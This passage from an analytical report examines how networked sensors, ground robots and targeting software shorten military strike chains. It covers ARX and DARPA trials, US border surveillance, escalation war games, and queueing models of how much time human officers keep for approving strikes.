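ARX's earlier claim makes the new one harder to understand. In 2025 the company said that the whole process from detection to strike took a few minutes, before any ground robot had joined Asgard. If that means five minutes, a tenfold improvement would cut it to 30 seconds, including the munition's flight. ARX was much more likely comparing the new link with something slower, such as a patrol that reports by voice radio. In that case, some of the improvement comes from using a robot at all, some from the Asgard software the brigade already had, and only the rest from connecting the two.

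The length of the cycle also depends on when timing starts and stops. The robot in the 2025 trial needed about 40 minutes to get into position, which is left out if timing starts at detection. If timing stops when headquarters receives the sighting, the approval and the flight are left out as well. Even an accurate total would not show how much of the time was spent on judgement, as with the times of the 2003 Baghdad strike.

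No one had finished assessing the technology, and the army did not confirm the tenfold figure in reports of the announcement. Brigadier Tom Robinson, who commands the 4th Brigade, said that such exercises help to assess how new technology affects soldiers' effectiveness, according to UA.News' *ARX Robotics integrates ground robot into British Army network*.

The tenfold claim may well be true of some comparison. Passing coordinates by computer is plainly faster than reading them out over a bad radio and writing them down. To make the claim useful, the army could have the same soldiers find the same targets with and without the link, then publish the times and the number of targets they missed or got wrong. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* similarly recommends that exercises for the wider programme test integration at a realistic scale and check its results on the battlefield. Another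 RUSI paper, *Making Sense of Britain's Digital Targeting Web*, notes that the initiative has no end state and no discrete outcomes, which makes it hard to say what would improve tenfold.

### One operator and four robots

The US research agency DARPA has tried a chain with far fewer people in it. In mid-October 2026, it sent four ground robots across a range at Fort Knox, Kentucky, as part of its RACER programme. Given satellite images and a tip about a simulated threat, the operator sent the robots to look. One scouted ahead while three waited. After the robots found a target about 300 yards away, one fired a simulated rocket at it, and the last robot came over a ridge to check the result, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon tests pack hunting with autonomous war robots*.

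Jason Gregory, a technical adviser at DARPA, said all the driving and detection were autonomous. "But they don't pull the trigger until a human says pull the trigger," he said. Three of the four robots also carried drones, which in a real attack could have inspected the target more closely or struck it from the air.

The sighting didn't have to pass from a platoon to a headquarters and then to a drone crew, so there were fewer chances to lose details such as the truck, the three people or the runner-up label. The operator could also send another robot for a second view before deciding. But nobody outside the team had to agree with the decision. In the British trial, the commander at headquarters had not chosen where to send the robot, and so might have been readier to doubt what it found.

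The tip may also lead an operator to accept a doubtful detection behind the ridge that he would question elsewhere. This is reasonable up to a point, because a good tip makes an enemy there more likely even before the robot reports anything. But if the tip came from a satellite image of a decoy, and the robot's camera picks up the same decoy, both sources are wrong for the same reason. The Fort Knox demonstration did not establish how often this would happen. DARPA planned more tests with serving soldiers for December.

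### When the target is another drone

Ground robots can also pass sightings to weapons that shoot drones down. L3Harris (2026), an American arms company, demonstrated a mobile counter-drone system with ARX at Project Convergence-Capstone 6, a US Army experiment. The company says the work gave insight into how counter-drone systems and ground robots "could work together", so it counts as a trial rather than a deployment.

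In the simplest arrangement, one vehicle carries a radar or camera and another carries the gun. The steps are the same as in the strike on the armoured vehicle, but there is much less time for them. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers a kilometre in 36 seconds. If the first vehicle needs 10 seconds to confirm a detection and the gun needs 10 to turn and aim, 16 seconds remain, which is probably too little time for a headquarters some kilometres away to decide whether to fire. The person in charge must therefore already be watching or decide in advance what the gun may shoot at.

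Location errors also add up between the two vehicles. A one-degree error in the first vehicle's bearing misplaces a drone a kilometre away by about 17 metres, and a one-degree error in aiming the second vehicle's gun may add another 17. A small drone is less than a metre across, so the gun needs its own camera to find it again. The camera also gives the operator a second look, which could reveal that the first vehicle has been tracking a bird.

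Mistakes usually do less harm when the target is a drone. Shooting down an army's own drone wastes money, but nobody is aboard. An automatic gun that fires at drones is therefore easier to justify than an automatic strike on a vehicle whose crew may have just climbed back in. But bullets that miss still fall to the ground, probably where neither vehicle's camera is pointing.

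## What changes when the network runs along a border

Soldiers along the American border with Mexico use some of the same cameras, lasers and software that a targeting chain needs. But they use them to detect people and report their locations, and a Border Patrol agent then normally drives out to make an arrest. The published accounts don't describe anyone ordering a strike.

### Gun sights without guns

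Some soldiers watch the border from inside Strykers, eight-wheeled armoured vehicles, through CROWS, the army's remote weapon station. In war they would use the same screen to aim a machine gun, but at the border "we don't have weapons mounted", an officer says in *DOD systems bolster border security operations* (Atlas, 2025). The cameras and laser rangefinder stay on the roof and let the crew spot people from further away. A photograph in the Department of War's *Army Armaments Center Develops New Counter-UAS Capability* shows a soldier still using the station this way in Texas in May 2026.

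The same officer said that a Stryker with a long-range scouting sensor, the LRAS3, gives the Border Patrol "the information and location needed to interdict suspected illegal aliens". The Gereon robot sent similar information to headquarters in Kenya, where the person who received it could launch a munition. A Border Patrol agent who receives it has to go to the location, where he can see for himself who is there and ask what they are doing.

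| System at the border | Where it is | Anyone aboard? | Use in war |
|---|---|---|---|
| G-BOSS(E) | Mast or tower | No; soldiers watch its screens | Watching for threats |
| LRAS3 | Stryker or hidden position | Yes, on a Stryker | Scouting for targets at long range |
| CROWS | Stryker | Yes | Aiming a machine gun |
| Common Sensor Payload | Aircraft, including the Gray Eagle drone | Not on a Gray Eagle | Tracking people and marking targets with a laser |
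| Lightfish | Rio Grande | No | Watching ships |

These systems matter here because of the network behind them. None is a patrol robot like the ones on the Gaza fence, since the Strykers have crews and the Lightfish is a boat. *CPE-IEW&S Systems Bolster Southern Border Security* (Edwards, 2025) describes the Integrated Sensor Architecture, software that lets different sensors share data. Operators can use it to merge detections from aircraft, ground vehicles and fixed towers into a single picture. A patrol robot could be added to that network as another sensor.

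According to Edwards, G-BOSS(E) can "detect, classify, identify, track and report". These tasks roughly correspond to find, fix and track, the first half of the American targeting sequence. Border agents then make an arrest, whereas an army would choose a weapon.

Counting one sighting twice does less harm at a border than in a strike chain. If a tower and a Stryker both report the same five people, the screen may show ten, and the Border Patrol then sends a second truck it doesn't need.

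### The boats on the Rio Grande

The Pentagon has been testing ten uncrewed boats on the Rio Grande, which forms much of the US-Mexico border. Reuters reported on them at the start of October 2026, and La República ran the agency's report as *EE.UU. ampliaría el uso de drones del tamaño de una canoa* (2026). The fullest version in another language is *ΗΠΑ: «Στρατός» αυτόνομων θαλάσσιων drones*, on the Greek news site Enikos. Each boat, a Lightfish made by the American company Seasats, is 3.3 metres long, runs on solar power and costs about $240,000. It has ordinary and infrared cameras and sonar, and a crew can launch it from the back of a pickup.

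The boats send their tracks to military software in real time, and alerts go to the border agency and the Coast Guard. The software includes Maven, which the Pentagon also uses to find targets in war, and systems from Anduril. Anduril's Lattice program carried messages in Asgard's first exercise.

According to Pentagon figures reported by Enikos, in an average month the boats contributed to 452 detections, 350 apprehensions and about 100 cases in which groups turned back after realising they had been spotted. The figures don't show how many of the arrests depended on the boats, since a tower or an agent might have found many of the same people. To estimate the boats' effect, the Pentagon would have to compare similar stretches of river, or similar months, with and without them.

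Apprehensions and turnbacks also add up to about 450, which is oddly close to the number of detections. Nearly every detection may have led to an apprehension or a turnback. It is at least as likely that the figures count different things, such as people arrested and groups turned back, or that staff recorded a detection only when it led to one of those outcomes. There is no figure for false alarms, so nobody can tell how often agents responded to a boat's alert and found only a fisherman.

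The turnbacks are even harder to interpret, because people who turn back may go home or may cross somewhere else the next night. M. Roosevelt Ditlevson, the assistant secretary responsible for homeland defence, said that people see the boat waiting and understand that it has detected them. American officials say that tighter control on land and targeted military operations have already pushed drug cartels towards coastal and sea routes, which suggests that at least some smugglers change routes rather than stop.

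The Pentagon is considering up to 50 more boats, which would cost about $12 million at the quoted price. It could use them to watch the Gulf of Mexico from Texas to Key West in the 2027 fiscal year, and later the waters off San Diego.

### What would make it a strike chain

None of these accounts describes a sighting at the border leading to a strike. For that to happen, the government would have to connect a weapon to the network, change the rule on when soldiers may use force, and authorize someone to order an attack. Connecting the weapon is a technical job, but the government can make the other two changes by order, within limits set by law.

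Much of the technical work is already done. A crew could put a machine gun back on CROWS. The Common Sensor Payload can mark an object with a laser for a guided weapon to follow, and the Gray Eagle can carry missiles. Engineers would still have to get a border track to the weapon's crew in a format their equipment can use, before the position is out of date.

Software can also change what an existing gun mount can do. In April 2026, at a test range in Maryland, the army used CROWS with new aiming software to shoot down small drones from a moving vehicle, according to the Department of War. The test was unrelated to the border, but the army can share such software across its vehicles, so a Stryker's abilities may change even though it looks the same.

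A new order could also be invisible, because it can change what forces do with equipment they already have. In September 2025, American forces began destroying boats they accused of carrying drugs, though the Coast Guard normally stops and searches such boats. The forces already had the aircraft, sensors and missiles, but the government changed what it allowed them to do after a sighting. There is no public sign that the border network supplied targets for those strikes.

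A network that is good at helping with arrests could become a bad strike chain overnight, because an order to use it for strikes would not make its sightings any more accurate. To send an agent, the software only has to detect whether someone seems to be crossing. The agent can work out the rest on arrival, and a location error of 35 metres hardly matters if he can look around. To order a strike, somebody has to know who the person is before anyone gets there.

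For the same reason, leaving the gun in the armoury is a better safeguard than mounting it and forbidding its use. If the rule changes or a soldier misunderstands it, someone still has to fetch the gun. Outsiders can also check whether a vehicle has a gun on its roof more easily than they can check its crew's orders.

### How a patrol robot might start a clash

The people the American network detects are mostly migrants and smugglers, and there is no hostile army on the other side of the border. On the border between India and China, or in the demilitarized zone between the two Koreas, a mistaken shot could kill a foreign soldier.

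Even an unarmed machine can end up close to a rival's forces. Enikos reports that in July 2026, in waters where the Philippines has economic rights, a commercial uncrewed boat called a Lightfish came near enough to a Chinese guided-missile destroyer to film it in detail. Sinking the boat would have cost its owner $240,000 and killed nobody.

In an invented example from a hostile land border, a patrol robot detects three men carrying long objects towards the fence at night. The objects are shovels for repairing a ditch, but the software labels the men as armed, and the network sends a drone to look. Soldiers across the border detect the drone and switch on an air-defence radar. The first army's software flags the radar as a sign of an attack and recommends moving armed robots forward. Each reaction is reasonable given the one before it, but the sequence began with the software mistaking shovels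 for weapons.

Automation makes this old problem unfold faster. If software passes on each report and starts the next step, commanders may not hear of the ditch until both sides are already aiming at each other. *Algorithmic Stability*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the fear of "flash wars", in which the speed of autonomous weapons leads to escalation that nobody intended.

Even a low error rate could matter on a long border. In the earlier example of patrol robots that flagged too many goats, 50 robots would produce about 5,000 false alarms a month. If only one false alarm in 10,000 led to a shot, that would mean a wrongful shot about every two months. Not every shot would hit someone, and most governments would not go to war over one that did, but they would have to deal with each case.

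History is the main reason to doubt this fear. CNAS (2024), another Washington think tank, argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare and leaders often hold back when the stakes are high. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Soviet troops shot down an American spy plane, and the United States did not retaliate. It was still a close call, since President Kennedy said he would attack the missile sites if it happened again. A commander whose robots are already exchanging fire might not have the time Kennedy had to decide.

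### When officers lost a drone

The best experimental evidence is about attacks on robots. *Wargame of Drones* (Lin-Greenberg, 2022) tested whether officers respond less violently to losing an uncrewed aircraft than a crewed one. The study split 28 people with military experience into seven teams and gave each team 30 minutes to plan a response to a crisis between two invented countries, Dakastan and Katunia.

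In every game, Katunia shot down an unarmed American reconnaissance plane over Dakastan, an American ally. The only difference was that four teams learned the plane was a Predator drone, while the other three learned it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

All three teams that lost a crewed plane recommended a military strike, while none of the four that lost a drone did. If only three of the seven teams had been inclined to strike whatever they lost, all three would have ended up in the crewed games by chance about one time in 35. Seven games are too few for a precise estimate, and Lin-Greenberg relied mainly on what the players said to each other.

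Players who lost a drone joked about it, and one said, "We are not going to war over a Predator." But they feared that doing nothing would invite another attack, so they proposed diplomatic protests, a higher alert or a show of force. One team planned to escort later drones with fighter jets and threatened to strike if Katunia attacked again.

Players who lost people were angrier and took more risks. Two of those teams sent forces into Katunia to recover the bodies, although they knew this could widen the conflict. They also tried to limit the danger, and one chose to attack aircraft hangars because that was less likely to kill anyone.

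The games could not show whether the officers were reacting to the kind of aircraft or to the four deaths. To separate the two, Lin-Greenberg ran a survey experiment with 158 American officers, in which the pilot of the crewed plane was killed, captured or rescued. The officers chose from five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they chose stronger responses for a crewed plane than for a drone, even when the pilot survived, so the deaths don't explain the whole difference.

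Two real cases fit the pattern. Turkey shot down a Russian drone in October 2015, and Russia publicly ignored it. When Turkey shot down a Russian jet a month later, Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. After Iran shot down a US Navy drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack rather than bombs. President Trump said having someone aboard would have made "a big, big difference."

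In a later book, Lin-Greenberg writes that drones "create new rungs on the escalation ladder", according to the MIT Security Studies Program's *How drones are altering contemporary warfare*. States can spy on each other with drones, and shoot them down, without killing anyone. That can keep a dispute small, but it also makes incidents easier to start. In another of his war games, players were more willing to shoot down a rival's drone if they expected little retaliation.

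Whether robots make a border safer overall depends on how many violent incidents occur and how likely each is to escalate. Suppose crewed patrols have two violent incidents a year, each with a 10% chance of leading to a wider clash. If uncrewed patrols cut that chance to 2%, the expected number of wider clashes falls as long as there are fewer than ten incidents a year. With more than ten, it rises.

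### When the machines acted quickly

Lin-Greenberg's players had half an hour to think, and their own machines did nothing in that time. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), from the American research institute RAND, describes a war game in which players used autonomous systems themselves, and the speed of those systems did lead to inadvertent escalation. The researchers call their work exploratory, and one game can show that such escalation is possible but not how likely it is.

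The players also changed how much autonomy their systems had to show resolve. A commander might switch a border gun from human in the loop to human on the loop for the same reason, but the other side may not notice, and the switch raises the risk of a mistaken shot either way.

RAND's researchers also found that crewed systems may be better than uncrewed ones at deterring an attack. An enemy who kills soldiers at a border post can expect the soldiers' country to respond, whereas an enemy who wrecks a few robots may expect only a protest. The officers in Lin-Greenberg's study reacted this way. Such restraint keeps the loss of a robot from starting a war, but it may also encourage enemies to attack robots.

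The researchers expect machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to calm things down. If the other side lowers its rifles and steps back, a soldier will probably understand the gesture, but detection software may only report that the same number of armed men are still there.

### How much carries over to the ground

The finding about lost drones probably applies fairly well when a neighbour destroys an empty patrol robot, because no one has died. But a robot that drives the same route every night is easy to attack repeatedly, and Lin-Greenberg expects states to lose patience if losses mount. In his scenario, the plane was also clearly over friendly territory. A ground robot with a position error of a few metres may be on the wrong side of a fence, and each government may believe that the other broke the rules.

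A neighbour can also carry a ground robot away in working order, perhaps with its machine gun. Three of the four teams that lost a Predator thought the wreckage wasn't worth a military operation, and the fourth would have launched one only if it was easy. If captors took a robot like the Jaguar across a border, destroying it by drone, as Israel planned, would mean an air strike on another country's land, possibly with soldiers near it.

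The evidence for restraint doesn't apply when the robot kills someone. If a patrol robot shoots a foreign soldier, that soldier's government is in much the same position as the three teams whose aircrew died, all of which chose to strike. The robot's owner may say that the gun malfunctioned, which might give both sides a way to avoid escalation or might equally sound like an excuse. Neither Lin-Greenberg's games nor his survey included a death caused by a machine, so they don't show which is more likely.

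False tracks raise a separate question of what people do when they don't know whether an attack has begun. Lin-Greenberg's players knew exactly what had happened, but officers at a fence at night might have only a label on a screen and the other side's reaction to go by.

Tarraf, Gilmore and colleagues (2020), in *An Experiment in Tactical Wargaming with Platforms Enabled by Artificial Intelligence*, added remotely operated and fully autonomous combat vehicles to a tabletop battle between companies of American and Russian-style forces. They studied how well the vehicles fought once a battle was under way, so the results tell us little about whether a patrol would start one. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, used a border dispute between two nuclear-armed countries, but AI systems played the game, so it tested their decisions and not how people respond to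 a robot's mistake.

A useful experiment would keep Lin-Greenberg's design and move it to a land border. Some teams would learn that a robot had killed one of their soldiers, others that a human sentry had done it, and others that the cause was unclear. The experiment would also include civilian leaders and officers from several countries, since his players were American and mostly military.

Governments could reduce the risk in advance. Players in a war game run by CNAS and the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, considered how uncrewed American and Chinese craft could avoid collisions at sea and in the air. They concluded that the United States should adopt safety rules for its own craft even if China refused to, Breaking Defense reports. On land, an army could similarly require any robot that loses its link or crosses the border to stop and disable its gun. The rule would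 prevent some accidents even without the neighbour's agreement, but the neighbour's soldiers would have to know about it and believe the army followed it before they could safely wait to see what a stray robot did.

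## How faster targeting changes the time left for a human decision

An army can make a targeting chain much faster without cutting the time for the person who approves the strike, because that decision is often only a small part of the total. Before it, software or a person has to notice the target, and the sighting has to reach a headquarters. The work there includes matching the sighting with other reports, checking for friendly aircraft and choosing a weapon, and the sighting may also wait in a queue. After the decision, the weapon still has to fly to the target.

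In a hypothetical targeting chain, a patrol robot detects an armoured vehicle. The army's new software cuts the time between detection and launch from 50 minutes to five.

| Step | Old chain | New chain |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 25 minutes | 1 minute |
| Staff handling | 20 minutes | 1 minute |
| Human decision | 5 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Total before flight | 50 minutes | 5 minutes |

The new chain in the table is ten times faster than the old one, the same speedup ARX claimed for Asgard, but the officer's time to decide falls by only two minutes, from five to three. If the army had left the officer all five minutes, the new chain would take seven minutes, still about seven times faster than the old one. Adding a six-minute flight to both chains brings the totals to 56 and 11 minutes, only about a fivefold improvement.

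Real targeting chains may have just as much time to cut outside the human decision. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran the Pentagon's AI programme Project Maven, recalled that before such software his people spent "like 3 percent of our time" analysing data and the other 97% collecting it, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* If software cut the collecting in a 100-minute job from 97 minutes to three, the job would be over 16 times faster and analysts would still have three minutes to analyse the data. Cukor was speaking from memory, though, and analysing data is a different task from approving a strike.

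Clearer data can make a decision both faster and better. *From Sensor to Shooter*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that when the data is ambiguous, "it stretches out the targeting decision". A person may decide better with three minutes and a sharp, recent picture than with five minutes and a blurred one.

### Targets that leave and commanders who want speed

At a congressional hearing in September 2026, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, said that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". According to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026), she argued that the person pressing the button often lacks the information, the time or the ability to challenge the machine's recommendation. Even if software saves time only on reporting and handling, people may have less time to decide because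 targets leave, commanders want speed and proposed targets accumulate.

Some targets are exposed for only a few minutes, as Rhodes, Hagen and Westergren (2007), in *New Tools Can Make Intelligence Collection More Responsive to Time-Sensitive Targets*, noted of individual terrorists. The longest possible decision time is then

*D* = *E* − (*R* + *H* + *F*),

where *E* is how long the target stays exposed after detection, and *R*, *H* and *F* are the times for reporting, handling and flight. If a target stays for five minutes, reporting and handling take one each and the flight takes two, the officer has one minute.

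Faster reporting gives this officer more time, since every minute saved on *R* is added to *D*. But the old chain took 45 minutes for reporting and handling, so the target would have left 40 minutes before anyone asked the officer about it. A faster chain therefore adds short decisions that nobody used to face. These can lower the average decision time even if officers spend as long as before deciding about a parked tank.

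The U.S. Air Force's *Annex 3-60 Targeting* defines time-sensitive targets as those that need an immediate response, either because they are valuable and fleeting or because they endanger friendly forces. If an officer waits too long over a rocket launcher that is about to fire, soldiers may die, whereas waiting too long over a valuable truck usually loses only an opportunity. The commander must also have validated such targets, so some of the judgement can take place before a target is sighted. The officer then has to decide only whether the launcher in view is one of those the commander meant.

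Commanders may also want speed when the target isn't moving. The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, Project Maven's targeting software, to match the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 staff instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders now hope that units can make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, according to *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024).

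If all 20 people in that cell did nothing but review targets, 1,000 decisions an hour would allow an average of 72 seconds for each. Harder decisions may get more time than that, because the goal counts dismissing targets as well as choosing them, and a person can dismiss an obvious bus in a second or two. But a goal stated in decisions per hour gives people a reason to hurry even when a target will still be there tomorrow.

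In June 2023, the XVIII Airborne Corps held an exercise called "1,000 Decisions an hour". Its purpose was to make sure the corps's data was ready, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*, so the name is poor evidence that people made sound judgements at that rate. The same article reports that the corps could complete the review of a sensitive target within two hours using its new software, a rare published time for an approval procedure. That time probably includes a lot of paperwork, but it shows how much longer an army may take when it considers a target sensitive.

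### When nominations queue for one reviewer

Suppose one officer reviews every nomination. Nominations arrive at an average rate of λ (lambda) a minute, and the officer can review an average of μ (mu) a minute. In the simplest model of a queue, the average time from a nomination's arrival to the verdict is

*T* = 1 / (μ − λ).

*T* includes both waiting and review. If the army wants *T* to be five minutes, μ must exceed λ by 0.2 per minute. At six nominations an hour, λ is 0.1 and μ has to be 0.3, so the officer can spend an average of 200 seconds on each review. At 30 an hour, λ is 0.5 and μ has to be 0.7, which leaves the officer an average of about 86 seconds per review, less than half as long, to meet the same five-minute target.

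Now suppose the officer keeps taking 200 seconds to review each nomination. At six nominations an hour, a verdict takes an average of five minutes, including the wait. At 12 it takes ten minutes, and at 17 it takes an hour. At 18 or more, the officer can never catch up. Pressure on a reviewer can therefore build suddenly, because going from 12 to 17 nominations an hour raises the average from ten minutes to an hour.

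The model assumes that nominations arrive at random and independently of one another, at a steady average rate. The officer reviews them in order, without breaks. Review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. The officer doesn't speed up when the queue grows, and no target leaves the queue before its turn. *T* is a long-run average. When it is five minutes, about one nomination in 20 takes more than 15 minutes.

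Most of these rules don't hold in real queues. A convoy of ten trucks can produce ten nominations at once, which lengthens the waits. Officers can take urgent cases first. If every review took the same time, the officer receiving 30 nominations an hour could spend 97 seconds on each instead of 86. These differences change the exact figures, but with a fixed deadline, more nominations still mean shorter reviews unless the army adds reviewers.

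Adding officers allows much more time for each decision. Two officers sharing one queue of 30 nominations an hour could spend an average of 162 seconds on each nomination and still meet the five-minute average.

Colonel Jeff Pickler, who commands a US Army task force in Europe, expects a war there to involve at least 1,500 targets a day, which he called "beyond the human scope", according to Dagens' *US Army says it is "drowning in data", forcing shift to AI*. Finding that many targets in thousands of reports is plausibly beyond human capacity, but reviewing 1,500 nominations for 200 seconds each would take about 83 hours of work a day, which 11 people could do in eight-hour shifts. The army would need more than 11 to keep the queue short, but far fewer than the 2,000 people in the old Iraq cell.

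An army can train more analysts fairly quickly, but adding officers who can order a strike is harder because it may not want many more people with that authority. If only a few senior officers hold it, they will have to rush their decisions. Extending the authority to more junior officers gives each case more time, but the people deciding have less experience.

The largest published target counts come from the American war with Iran in 2026. The United States struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds, and CSIS says Maven helped. But planners may have chosen many of those targets long before the war, so the rate of strikes doesn't show how fast anyone approved them. In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book on Maven, says many targets would have been moving and some may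 not have been on any earlier list, but she gives no numbers.

Maven can now process 5,000 targets a day, up from about 1,000, according to GZERO Media (2026), which relays Manson's reporting. "Process" could mean anything from listing a target to approving it. Manson also reports that people are losing the ability to cross-check what they approve. AI has sped up finding and fixing targets, the steps before anyone authorizes a strike. This doesn't necessarily shorten the decision, but if the number of reviewers stayed the same, they would have less time for each target.

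### Twenty seconds in Arizona

In September 2020 the US Army held the first Project Convergence, a series of large experiments linking sensors to weapons, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. Officials claimed to have cut the time from sensor to shooter from 20 minutes to 20 seconds. Timing started when a sensor had collected its data and stopped when a weapon received the order to engage, according to C4ISRNET's *The Army just conducted a massive test of its battlefield artificial intelligence* (2020). The figure therefore includes the software's search of the data, reporting, handling and the human decision, but not the weapon's flight to the target.

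In one demonstration, satellites sent images of the range to a ground station in Washington state, where a program called Prometheus picked out targets. Another program, FIRESTORM, recommended a long-range cannon. Operators approved, and the cannon fired at a target 40 km away. "A human then said, Yes, we want to shoot at that target," said Brigadier General Ross Coffman, who helped run the experiment.

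If the whole sequence took 20 seconds, the person approving the target had less than that to decide, and nobody published the exact time. This is the strongest evidence in these trials for the fear that human approval will become automatic. But the person was working on a test range, where the targets were props and civilians were unlikely to walk past. Quick approval was reasonable there, and it is weak evidence of how long the same person would take to approve a target in a village.

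Prometheus was still inaccurate enough that operators sometimes sent a drone to confirm what it had found. This check would be hard to fit into 20 seconds unless the drone was already close by.

Other accounts of the same project give times for different intervals. According to Breaking Defense's *Target Gone In 20 Seconds*, General Mike Murray, who ran Army Futures Command, also said "less than 20 seconds", but he was counting from detection until the artillery opened fire, which would have to include the gun crew's work. He described "some success" with "very immature technologies". The U.S. Army's *Project Convergence a generational shift for Army* describes the aim as cutting the time between identifying a target and "prosecution", which may include the strike itself, from minutes to seconds. Roque (2020), who watched the September demonstration for the defence publisher Janes, reported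 several misfires. The published times do not show how those runs were counted.

### Speed claims since 2020

Later claims vary even more in what they measure, and none of them gives the time a person spent deciding.

| Trial | Claim | What was timed |
|---|---|---|
| Project Convergence, 2024 | 100 times faster | Passing data to weapons crews |
| Project Dynamis, March 2026 | Up to 80% less time | Keeping aircraft clear of rockets |
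| African Lion, May 2026 | "Two or three hours" to three minutes | One strike decision; steps not separated |
| Project Convergence, July 2026 | Days or hours to seconds | Planning a mission; an aim for the software |
| Army command network, November 2026 | Minutes to milliseconds | Identification to attack; no timings given |

The 2024 figure comes from Alex Miller, an adviser to the army's chief of staff, who said data was reaching weapons crews "two orders of magnitude" faster than at the first Project Convergence. A hundredfold cut to the 20 seconds claimed in 2020 would leave a fifth of a second, so he must have been timing something narrower. Defense One's *Targeting time shrinks from minutes to seconds in Army experiment* (2024) reports that he credited simpler rules for part of the gain. By not over-classifying information, soldiers could send it to allies without a person relaying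 or clearing it first. Removing that person did not reduce the role of the officer who approved strikes, but it meant one fewer person who might have noticed a mistake.

Defense One also reports that some Russian artillery crews could target Ukrainian positions within three minutes of spotting them, even without advanced networks.

Project Dynamis, a Marine Corps programme, provides the most useful of the later figures because it covers a single step. Before launching rockets, staff have to make sure that no friendly aircraft will cross the rockets' path. In the U.S. Marine Corps' *Closing the Sensor-to-Shooter Gap, One Dynamis Serial at a Time* (2026), Marines say that sharing the flight path digitally cut this work by up to 80%. At that rate, a ten-minute check could take two minutes and leave the officer eight more to decide, though the Marines don't say whether the officer got the extra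 time.

The African Lion exercise in Morocco included a drill in which someone at an operations centre approved a target and ordered an artillery unit to strike it. Lieutenant Colonel Ramon Leonguerrero told CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) that this took three minutes and "might have taken two or three hours" five years earlier. The three minutes must include the approval, so the person had less than that to decide. The two-to-three-hour figure is an estimate, not a timed result. An armed ground robot was also at the exercise, with a remote operator controlling its gun, but CBS News doesn't connect it to the three-minute strike.

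In July 2026 army researchers took a planning tool called COA-GPT to Project Convergence. The tool is meant to cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning*. Planning happens before the targeting chain starts, so the tool would not speed up strike approval even if it worked as intended.

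*Army Breaks "New" Ground Connecting Weapons Systems For War* (Osborn, 2026) makes the boldest claim, that the progression from identification to attack takes milliseconds. No person can look at a picture and decide that quickly, so either the figure covers only the movement of data or nobody approved the attack. The officer Osborn quotes says only that things happen at "higher rates of speed", and elsewhere the article gives "minutes to seconds".

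Similar claims come from the war in Iran. Admiral Brad Cooper wrote in March 2026 that people would always make the final decision, and that AI could turn work that took hours or days into seconds (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, *Beyond Targeting*, 2026). Both can be true if he meant the work of searching images and matching reports.

In an exercise, software could easily record when a nomination opens on the officer's screen and when the officer answers, and testers could add whether the answer was right. Without such figures, it is hard to judge the proposal in *Minutes to seconds to machines running the whole show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, for a default minimum of five seconds for lethal decisions that are not urgent. Commanders could waive the minimum. It would rule out approval in milliseconds, but five seconds is barely enough to find the vehicle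 in the picture, and the exemption for urgent decisions covers the fleeting targets over which officers are most likely to hurry.

### A second look during the flight

Nobody can call back an ordinary shell once a cannon has fired it. With a loitering munition, people may have time to change their minds after launch, though usually much less than the full flight time.

Suppose a munition flies at 100 km/h towards a reported armoured vehicle 10 km away. The flight takes six minutes, but if the operator can recognise the vehicle on the munition's camera only from the last kilometre, 36 seconds remain before impact. Transmission delay, the operator's reaction time and the final stretch, when the munition can no longer turn away, might take up ten of those seconds. That leaves 26 seconds for the operator to check the target and decide whether to abort, for example because the vehicle is a tractor.

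The operator may have no time to notice people. If the camera can't show a person clearly until the munition is 250 metres away, only nine seconds remain before impact. With a ten-second delay, the operator is already too late to stop it.

A munition that can stay up for 40 minutes, like the Switchblade 600, can solve this problem temporarily by circling the vehicle while somebody studies it. The time available then depends on the battery, whether the enemy shoots the munition down, and how long the vehicle stays. The operator also needs orders to look before diving, because the munition can strike without circling first.

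The ground robot that found the vehicle can keep watching it, as the Gereon did in Kenya, so someone could see the crew climb back in while the munition is still five minutes away. That person also needs to know what the officer approved. An operator who received only coordinates and the words "armoured vehicle" may see three people beside it and not realise that the officer thought it was empty.

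The link to the munition is most likely to fail just as the picture becomes useful, because the munition is then descending behind hills and buildings and may be getting closer to enemy jammers. If the link fails, the attack stops only if the force has set the munition to break off unless a person confirms the attack.

Engineers have long wanted links to weapons in flight, partly to reduce errors in a moving target's position. The same link can also carry an order to call off the strike. Slides from 2004 published by NDIA, an American defence industry association, give an example timeline of 20 + 20 + 240 seconds. The last figure is presumably the flight time, which would be 86% of the total. The slides list updates during the flight as a way to reduce such errors, and show a person in the loop until impact.

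Designers also try to shorten the weapon's flight time. The National Academies' *2002 Assessment of the Office of Naval Research's Air and Surface Weapons* (2002) describes this approach alongside faster identification and decisions. A faster missile can hit more targets that appear only briefly, but it leaves less time to call off a mistaken strike.

Launching a loitering munition early, by contrast, gives the officer more time to decide but less time to call off the attack, because most of the flight is over before anyone nominates a target. If the target stays for five minutes, and reporting and handling take a minute each, a two-minute flight leaves the officer one minute to decide. If the munition is already circling overhead and needs only 20 seconds to dive, the officer has two minutes and 40 seconds. After approving the attack, though, the officer has at most 20 seconds to call it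 off, instead of two minutes.

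## How people judge targets that a machine proposes

An officer with plenty of time can still approve a wrong target because software has already labelled it an enemy. Approval works as a check only if the officer rejects most of the machine's mistakes and approves most of its correct proposals. Armies have published almost nothing about how often officers do either. The best evidence comes from experiments in which researchers deliberately gave people bad advice, and from accounts of how soldiers used such systems in Iraq and Gaza.

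### Pilots and a false fire warning

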